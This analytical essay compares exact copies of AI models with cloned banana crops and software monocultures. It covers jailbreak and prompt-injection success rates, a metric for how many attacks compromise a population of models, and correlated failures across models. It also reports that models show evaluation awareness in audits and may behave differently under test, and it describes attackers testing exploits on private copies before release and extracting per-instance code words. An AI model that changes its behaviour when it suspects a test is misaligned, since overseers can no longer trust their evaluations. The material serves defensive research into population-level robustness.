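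When testers find a weakness, a developer can replace the template on every machine. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks for testing later models and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. In Anthropic's coding tests, 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, more than ten times the rate for Opus 5. Growers can't improve a planted clone this way and have to replant.

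A new template can also spread a fault to every user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every test of prompt injection. However, when tested as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

A test of one copy can mislead if the copy behaves differently when it appears to be under test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of its models' internal activity during automated audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, the examination linked signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the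 model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness makes the model harder to predict in real use.

The same uncertainty would affect anyone rehearsing an exploit. If the digital bookkeeper suspected that an offer of £14 was only a test, she might refuse it and wait for a better one.

Identical copies make it easier to investigate an attack afterwards. An operator who has saved everything an instance read can give the same material to fresh copies, leaving out one item at a time, until the harmful behaviour disappears. Doctors can't investigate an infection this way because they can't return a patient to the state they were in before it.

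Copies are much less useful than independent reviewers for checking one another's work. If three independent reviewers each miss one hidden attack in ten, all three will miss the same attack only once in a thousand. Three copies that read the same material and always pick the highest-scoring token will all miss it one time in ten, just as a single copy would. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this shared failure monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Using different models may help less than expected, since Gradient Institute reports that shared errors are most common among the largest and most accurate ones.

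Some attackers might alter a copy's parameters instead of deceiving it. An operator who compares the copy's hash with the master's will discover the change at once. But the hash covers only the parameters, so it still matches if an attacker plants a false instruction in an assistant's saved notes. The operator could hash the notes too, but that hash would change every time the assistant added a genuine note.

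## How many attacks it takes to compromise a clone or a set of copies

Two chatbots might each be vulnerable to three attacks out of ten, but this success rate does not show whether the same three attacks work on both. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues designed systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) to account for this overlap by counting the different attacks needed to compromise most or all of a population.

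### Finding the fewest attacks

The count starts from one task, such as a particular forbidden request, and all the altered versions of it that an attacker could send. Each version is one attack, which compromises some members of the population and not others. The formula is:

SAR = (1 ÷ M) × min{ |V| : |C(V)| ÷ M ≥ 1 − δ }

SAR is the size of the smallest set of attacks that compromises at least a share 1 − δ of the population, divided by the number of members, M. The share 1 − δ is called the coverage, and δ is the share the attacker is allowed to miss. For a set of attacks V, |V| is the number of attacks in it, and C(V) is the group of members that at least one of those attacks compromises. V reaches the coverage if C(V) includes at least a share 1 − δ of the population. If no set does, SAR is 1 by definition.

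Suppose a population has six models. Attack A compromises models 1, 2 and 3, attack B compromises 4, 5 and 6, and attack C compromises 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the attacker needs to compromise only four models, C is enough, and SAR is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. To compromise all six, the attacker needs A and B, and SAR is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

This is a set cover problem, which asks for the fewest of many overlapping sets that together include everything. No known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The problem is harder still for an attacker, who cannot list the sets beforehand and learns which models an attack compromises only by trying it.

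Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate SAR with a greedy method. They search for an attack that compromises as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they reach the target. In the example, the greedy method picks C first because it compromises the most models. It then needs A for model 3 and B for model 6, so it uses three attacks when two would be enough. The estimate can therefore be too high, but never too low.

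The paper proves that the greedy method uses at most 1 + ln(τ) ÷ α times the smallest possible number of attacks, where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the number of models the attacker has to compromise. α measures the quality of the search. It is 1 if each search finds the best attack available, and 0.5 if each finds one that compromises only half as many models as the best would. For six models, the limit is 2.8 times the smallest possible number with perfect searches and 4.6 times with α at 0.5. For a million models and perfect searches, it is 14.8 times. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the result as a guide rather than a guarantee, because nobody can observe α without already knowing the best attack.

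Exact copies don't require such a search through combinations, because when they are deterministic and receive the same input, an attack compromises either all of them or none. If any attack works, SAR is 1 ÷ M at every coverage, the lowest possible value, which is one in a million for a million copies. If no attack works, SAR is 1.

This makes an average SAR over many requests hard to interpret. If a million copies resist every attack on nine requests in ten and fall to a single attack on the tenth, their average SAR is 0.9, although they have no variety. A high average can mean that the members are strong, varied, or both.

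### Three populations of a million

A cloned crop contains a few plants that the usual attack does not compromise. Hwang and Ko report in *Somaclonal Variation of Bananas and Screening for Resistance to Fusarium Wilt* that six of the 17,979 plantlets in Taiwan's first large banana trial (about 334 per million) were highly resistant.

Ordinary clones probably contain fewer resistant plants than tissue-cultured ones, because tissue culture increases variation. Hwang and Ko found visible changes in about 3 per cent of tissue-cultured Cavendish plants but in none of 40,000 grown from suckers. An earlier search used more than 3,000 suckers from healthy plants in badly diseased fields. Eight clones still looked resistant after five years, but these too were diseased by the end of the sixth. A rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, is therefore a reasonable second assumption, though nobody has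 measured it.

The table compares these clones with a million exact copies and with a million hosts split equally among ten types, where each type needs its own attack. It gives the number of different attacks needed, assuming that no attack compromises the resistant plants.

| Share compromised | Exact copies | Clone, 334 resistant | Clone, 100 resistant | Ten equal types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
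| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 | impossible | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | impossible | impossible | 10 |

Up to 99.9 per cent coverage, the clones are as easy to compromise as the copies. The clone with 100 resistant plants differs from the copies only above 99.99 per cent, and the one with 334 only above about 99.97 per cent. The difference in SAR is enormous, because the clone's value jumps from one in a million to 1, the maximum, but a grower who needs this year's harvest would hardly notice it.

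The survivors matter more to anyone who wants to replant. Epp estimates in *Somaclonal Variation in Bananas* that growers can increase their plants about eightfold a year using suckers. At that rate, 334 survivors would become more than a million plants in four years, and 100 survivors would do so in five. A compromised set of copies has no resistant members to multiply. The operator can start a million new instances from the master at once, but the same attack will work on them until somebody changes the master.

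Ten types do much better than the clone at moderate coverage, because the attacker needs a new attack for each additional tenth of the population. Ten types of unequal size would do less well. If one type made up 43 per cent of the million, a single attack could compromise 430,000 members. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) cites a study of computer networks by Sean Gorman in which the danger from one dominant platform rose sharply at that same share.

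The column for exact copies assumes that every copy faces the attack under the same conditions. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier argues that this is rarely true of computers. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or 1 per cent at most. Computers running the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs, updates and settings. Instances of an AI model also run with different instructions and safeguards, so an attacker may need a separate attack for each common configuration. If so, the population is closer to the last column of the table than to the first.

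By contrast, choosing words at random gives exact copies little lasting protection. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of compromising a copy, about 244 of the million copies remain uncompromised after 12 rounds. That is fewer than the 334 resistant banana plants, which would survive any number of rounds. Repeated uses of the same attack count once toward SAR.

### Average losses and how widely they vary

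SAR assumes that the attacker can look for the best attacks. Someone who sends an untested attack has no such advantage. If the attack has a probability of 0.01 of working on a target of any given type, it compromises 10,000 members on average, whether the million are exact copies or independent members, each with its own weaknesses. But the standard deviations are far apart:

- exact copies: 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99,500
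- independent members: √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

Almost every attack on the independent members compromises between 9,700 and 10,300 of them. The standard deviation for the banana clone is practically the same as for the copies, since the 334 resistant plants change it by only about 30. For ten equal types, the standard deviation is about 31,500.

Members need not be identical for losses to vary this widely. Let N be the population's size, p the probability that an attack works on any one member, and ρ the correlation between two members' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Then:

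standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With a million members, p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, or 100 times what it would be if the members were independent. Even so, in a test of only two members, the two would seem almost unrelated.

Such swings cost money even when the average stays the same, because a firm has to hold reserves against its worst outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the reserves needed against losses caused by AI agents, at a 99 per cent level of safety. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the reserve falls to $153 per agent, closer to the average loss of $59. If the 256 agents share one base model, the reserve is $782 per agent, about five times as much as for independent agents.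 These figures come from a mathematical model, not from records of actual losses. The modelled agents are also not perfect copies facing the same input. If they always failed together, pooling them would save nothing, and each would need the full $2,245.

A set of exact copies can be safer than a population of independent members for an owner who could not survive even one breach. If an untested attack has a 1% chance of compromising any given member, a thousand exact copies all escape it 99 times in 100, while a thousand independent members all escape it about once in 23,000 times (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

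### What changes when the attacker can search

Now suppose the attacker tries attacks on one private specimen until something works, and only then releases the successful attack, once, to the whole population. The search takes 100 attempts on average, whatever the population. The number of victims depends on how many others share the specimen's weakness:

| Population of a million | Average victims of one tested attack |
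|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1,000,000 |
| Clone, 334 resistant | 999,666 |
| Ten equal types | 109,000 |
| Independent members | 10,001 |

The averages were equal before because 99 in 100 releases failed completely against the copies. Searching in private removes those failures and leaves only releases that compromise every copy. It gives almost no advantage against the independent members, because an attack that works on one still has only a 1 per cent chance with each of the others. With ten types, the attack compromises all 100,000 members of the specimen's type and, on average, 9,000 of the other 900,000. The figure for the clone assumes that the specimen is an ordinary plant, not a resistant one.

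The attacker's advantage comes from testing attacks before release. Sending 100 different untested attacks to every member would compromise about 634,000 members on average in either of the extreme populations, but it would take 100 million deliveries that the defenders could see. An attacker who first tests on copies needs about 100 private attempts and a million deliveries.

An attacker who can choose among attacks therefore benefits from the wide variation in losses. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 attacks on a good sample of the population and releases the best. Against independent members, the best attack would compromise about 10,300, hardly more than the average. Against ten types, it would probably work on two of them and compromise 200,000. Against exact copies, it would compromise all one million unless all 1,000 attacks failed, which would happen in about one in 23,000 such searches.

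An attacker without a private specimen can also search for a working attack by trying a different one on each member of the population. Geer calculates a company's odds of infection with the same formula that applies to repeated tries against one system. In a company with 5,000 computers, the chance that at least one is infected reaches one half when each has a risk of about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 computers, it reaches one half when each has a risk of about 1 in 144,000.

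Geer assumes that an infection will spread through the company once it gets in. This is reasonable if the computers are alike, since an attack that worked on one should work on the others. If their weaknesses were independent, the same attack would on average work on fewer than one of the remaining 4,999. A large set of copies therefore gives the attacker many places to try different attacks, and any that succeeds can be used on the rest.

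### How related AI models compare

Different AI models fall somewhere between exact copies and independent systems, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured where some of them fall. They began with three pools of 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits. Models in the least varied pool shared a design and training images and differed only in their random starting parameters. The middle pool also varied the training images and methods, and the most varied pool added differences in design. An attack made small changes to an image's pixels and succeeded if a model's answer changed.

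The most varied pool had a much higher SAR than the others when the team allowed only very small changes, and its SAR was still the highest when they allowed larger ones. Its models were also the most accurate on average, at 99.2 per cent compared with 98.0 and 98.3 for the others. They may have been harder to attack individually, which would also raise SAR.

A further experiment tested the effect of variety more directly. The team trained a teacher model, used it to label 240,000 images of digits, and then trained the 20 most varied models further on those labels. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer attacks to compromise 85 per cent of the pool, although the success rate against individual models hardly changed. The extra training had made the models' weaknesses more alike.

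The language-model experiments followed the same plan. One pool held six models, five Qwen and one Llama, and another held eight models from five developers. The team trained each pool on reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then on reasoning written by Claude Opus. They attacked the models with altered versions of harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged whether each response was harmful. The table shows the average number of different attacks needed per request.

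| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, any three | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, all eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, any four | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Training on shared teachers moved both pools towards the behaviour of exact copies, for which every number in the table would be 1. DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the pool of eight models and Claude Opus on the pool of six. Even before that training, two attacks were typically enough to compromise half of the eight models, although they came from five developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a pool may be less diverse than its list of suppliers suggests, because models from different companies share errors.

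The team also tracked ten smaller language models as they learned from DeepSeek-R1. SAR at 85 per cent coverage fell by 15.0 per cent, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by 5.3 per cent. SAR also began to fall earlier, after 5 per cent of a full pass through the training data, compared with about 15 per cent for individual resistance.

These results are weaker evidence for a shared teacher's influence than they first appear. The experiments compare each pool before and after training, and further training can weaken a model's refusals whoever the teacher is. The paper describes the six original models as base models without safety training, though, so they may have had few refusals to lose. When the search could not reach the target for a request, the team set SAR at 1, as though every model needed its own attack. Some of the fall in the averages could therefore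 come from requests for which the search reached the target only after training, rather than from weaknesses the models came to share.

The search could also have become more effective after training, which would lower the estimate even if the true SAR stayed the same. Three other ways of generating attacks gave the same trend, which makes this less likely, but at least two of those tests used only 15 to 25 requests. The paper also names the Claude teacher as Opus 4.6 in some places and Opus 4.5 in others, and gives the number of requests in the main tests as 100 in one place and 25 in another.

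The attackers in the main experiments had the model files and could see the probabilities the models gave to each word. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually has much less information and would probably need more attempts. SAR does not include failed attempts, because it counts only the attacks that end up in the set. A million exact copies have a SAR of one in a million whether the attacker finds the exploit on the tenth attempt or the ten-millionth.

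## Adding differences to copies on purpose

Operators can add differences to exact copies after making them. An added difference can protect a population the way the few resistant plants protect a cloned crop only if it lasts from one attack to the next and changes the part of the system that the attack uses. Security researchers have been adding differences to identical computers since the 1990s, so their results are a useful guide to what might work for copied minds.

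### Random layouts in memory

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, took the idea from biology. They noted that a stable ecosystem contains many species and that each vertebrate has its own set of immune defences, while manufacturers make huge numbers of identical machines.

Forrest and colleagues proposed making computers differ only in details that users never see, because users want every copy of a program to behave the same way. One such detail is where in memory a program keeps each piece of data. Programming languages don't specify many of these details, but software makers usually choose the same ones for every computer.

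Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on buffer overflows. In this kind of attack, a program copies an input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring data that controls what the program does next. The attacker needs to know how far apart the space and the control data are in memory. The researchers altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to each larger block of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program and had a negligible effect on the speed of two other programs. But they tested only one attack, and because the padding came in steps of 8 bytes, each block had only eight possible sizes.

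Most operating systems now do something similar, called address randomisation. Each time a program starts, the system picks random positions in memory for its main parts. With n random bits there are 2ⁿ possible positions, so a single guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed that randomizing too few bits gives little protection. On the 32-bit computers common at the time, a Linux system with this defence randomized only 16 bits of the address they needed to find, which left 65,536 possible positions. Their attack on a web server found the right one in 216 seconds on average. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, but its replacement had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out positions one by one and needed about 32,768 guesses on average.

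If the server had chosen a new layout after every crash, the attacker could not have ruled out any layouts and would have needed 65,536 guesses on average. That is only twice as many, the same as adding one random bit. The number of possible layouts therefore matters far more than how often the server's layout changes.

With random layouts, the attacker still has to repeat the search on each machine. At 216 seconds per machine, compromising a thousand machines one after another would take 60 hours. If the layouts were identical, the attacker would need to search only once. But Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the defence would do little more than slow a worm slightly. They suggested moving to 64-bit computers, which have room for many more positions.

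That move has since happened. According to *Oreo* (2024), Linux now gives ordinary programs 28 random bits by default. At the speed of the 2004 attack, the same search would take about ten days, 4,096 times as long, and crash the program around 134 million times. An operator would probably notice. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gets only 9 bits, or 512 possible positions.

Attackers can also learn the layout instead of guessing it, and *LIPPEN* (2026) points out that the protection then fails. *Oreo* proposes a defence against attacks that discover the layout through the processor's behaviour. Some systems still have no randomisation. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, found nearly identical layouts across instances of OSv, a stripped-down operating system for running a single program, and added random positions.

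In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed a defence that does not depend on a secret. Their system runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for differences in behaviour. For example, one variant could use only the lower half of memory and another only the upper half, so that no address is valid in both. An attacker would have to compromise every variant at once with the same input.

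Random memory layouts can protect the software that runs an AI model, but not the model's judgement. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their methods cannot repair flaws in what a program is designed to do. A deceptive prompt exploits the model's calculations, which give the same result wherever the parameters sit in memory.

### Programs written independently

Another way to add differences is to have several people write the same program separately and use the answer most versions give. Chen and Avizienis proposed this method, called N-version programming, to protect against mistakes rather than attacks. If each of three versions fails on one in 1,000 inputs, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

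In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked without communicating. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

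Eckhardt and Lee had already given a reason for this, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write and check code. Some inputs are hard for everybody. Let a and b be the chances that two programs fail on a particular input. Then, averaging over all inputs:

chance that both fail = average(a) × average(b) + covariance(a, b)

The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. If both programs fail 10 per cent of the time on the same tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, each fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall. They fail together once in 1,000 inputs, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

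In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and 48 did. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

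The failures had little to do with the choice of language or tool. Among pairs of programs written in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was that many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted an error whenever at least two of the three were wrong.

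| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

The overall averages combine groups that never failed with groups that failed on a mean of about 416 inputs, almost as many as the worst group. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes made by only one program, but it had almost no effect on a shared mistake when two programs in a group had made it.

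A shared mistake matters more when there is an attacker. A random input triggers this one about once in 2,400 tries, but an attacker who knew about it could trigger it every time. The study used only one task and one attempt per combination, so other tasks may give different numbers. Ghanem counts two studies in 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, and both found many shared failures.

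### Whether different AI models fail differently

An operator could also replace some copies of an AI model with a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the study that Gradient Institute cites, found that in a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, agreement was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

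Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but in the larger set each of these factors raised agreement by only about seven percentage points. Accurate models tended to share errors, as Gradient Institute also reports, and this held even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this agreement may arise simply because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others.

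Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use AI models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers used one ranking for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion caused by copying, but still excluded far more people than independent choices would. Some of those still excluded probably suited none of the jobs.

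A more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models will fail together. The researchers had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together, since texts with shared patterns make a smaller file. They corrected for how often each character appeared, then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions.

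Pairs of models whose writing shared fewer patterns made the same mistakes less often. The shared failure rate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The rate barely changed with how much the answers differed in meaning (0.141 and 0.139). The link with shared patterns appeared on all ten question sets but was weak, with a correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and meaning. The study did not test whether choosing the most different models would make a group of them more reliable.

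Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that more capable models acted more alike. They gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions and removed the part of each model's response that depended on the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more similar among models that ranked higher on general tests, while sharing a maker had no significant effect. The result comes from only 21 pairs of models, and some of the similarity may be sensible reactions to the same market news.

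This similarity limits what mixing can achieve, for the same reason that correlated failures make a population's losses vary widely. Averaging over more traders cancels only the part of their behaviour they do not share. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 of that, about 48 per cent, would remain however many traders took part.

They then ran simulated markets in which copies of a single model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value. The researchers also gave every copy eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets made up entirely of copies, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Every trade pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only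 42 to 68 per cent did when they were false, depending on the model.

This experiment comes close to directly testing one exploit on many copies. The same false claim worked on all three models tested, so replacing one model with another would not have helped much. But each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better.

### Training again on the same data

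Training a completely different model is expensive. A developer could instead train the same design several times on the same data, starting from different random parameters. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse mathematically when this helps. They ask how likely all the resulting models are to misjudge the same case.

Whether training models from different random starts helps with a mistake depends on its cause. If a model gets a case wrong because of its random start, a model with a different start may get it right, and the chance that all the models fail shrinks quickly as their number grows. If the training data contain nothing about the case, new random starts will not supply the missing information.

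Suppose a rare kind of fraud makes up one in 1,000 of the examples a developer collects. The chance that 1,000 random examples include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and no model trained on such a set would have seen that fraud. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 examples, and to one in a million about 13,800. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case every training method needs more examples in this way to reduce the risk of failure. Collecting separate data for each model would work better. If five models each had a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and each learned from its own independently collected data, all five would misjudge it about one time in 3,000.

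The proof applies to simple yes-or-no classifiers, not chatbots. Experiments with small image classifiers gave a similar result. In the SAR tests, classifiers that differed only in their random start were easier to compromise together than those that also differed in design and training.

### New names or new parameters

The easiest way to make copies of an AI model differ is to change what they read, such as by giving each one its own name, persona or instructions. These differences last as long as the operator keeps them, but they protect against an exploit only if it depends on the text that varies.

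Direct tests of names and personas as a defence against shared exploits are hard to find. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that changing a model's prompts or temperature did not remove the sameness in the code it wrote, but that study measured variety in ordinary output, not resistance to attack. Irrelevant details can, however, change a model's answer. Ghanem describes research in which, in about one case in six, trivial renaming inside a piece of code reversed GPT-4's verdict on whether the code was vulnerable. A new persona might therefore block some exploits by accident, but it could just as easily let others through.

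The evidence is stronger for larger changes in an instance's situation. In the prompt-injection tests, changing the task or working environment blocked some attacks, but others still worked. Ghanem adds that identical prompts and tools can be a shared weakness, because any flaw in them appears in every instance that uses them.

An operator could try to imitate address randomisation by giving each instance its own secret code word and telling it to obey only instructions that contain the word. But a model may not follow this rule, and many exploits work by getting a model to ignore such rules, whereas an attack that uses the wrong memory address fails whatever the attacker writes. An attacker might also persuade the instance to reveal the word.

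Changing the parameters alters the part of the model that most exploits use. A new template can be much harder to attack, as Anthropic showed when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Small changes may do much less. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models, one of which could also process images, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral 7B on the same examples in a different order. The two versions gave the same answers to most reading questions, though they often differed on mathematics. Neither study tested whether the models were vulnerable to the same exploits.

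A developer who knows how to make a template that resists an attack can give it to every instance, so mixing templates is useful mainly against attacks that nobody has found yet. The drawback is that the developer has to test and improve each template separately.

A second template needs to differ only slightly from the first to match a clone's average number of survivors. Suppose an operator runs template A on half of a million instances and template B on the other half. An attacker searches a private copy of A for an exploit and uses it once on every instance. If half of A's exploits also work on B, the attack compromises 750,000 instances on average, compared with 999,666 plants in the clone with 334 resistant members. The average number of survivors would equal the clone's even if B resisted only one in 1,500 of the exploits that work on A. In that case, though, all 500,000 instances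 of B would survive about one attack in 1,500 and no instances would survive the others, whereas the resistant plants survive every time.

An attacker with private copies of both templates can find an exploit for each, so the second template roughly doubles the search work. The operator could instead follow Cox and colleagues, run both templates on every request and act only when their outputs agree. A single input would then have to exploit both. If 1 per cent of attacks work on each template and the two fail independently, one attack in 10,000 would succeed, but if half of A's exploits also work on B, the figure is one in 200. The operator would need twice the computing and would sometimes reject a legitimate request because the templates disagreed.
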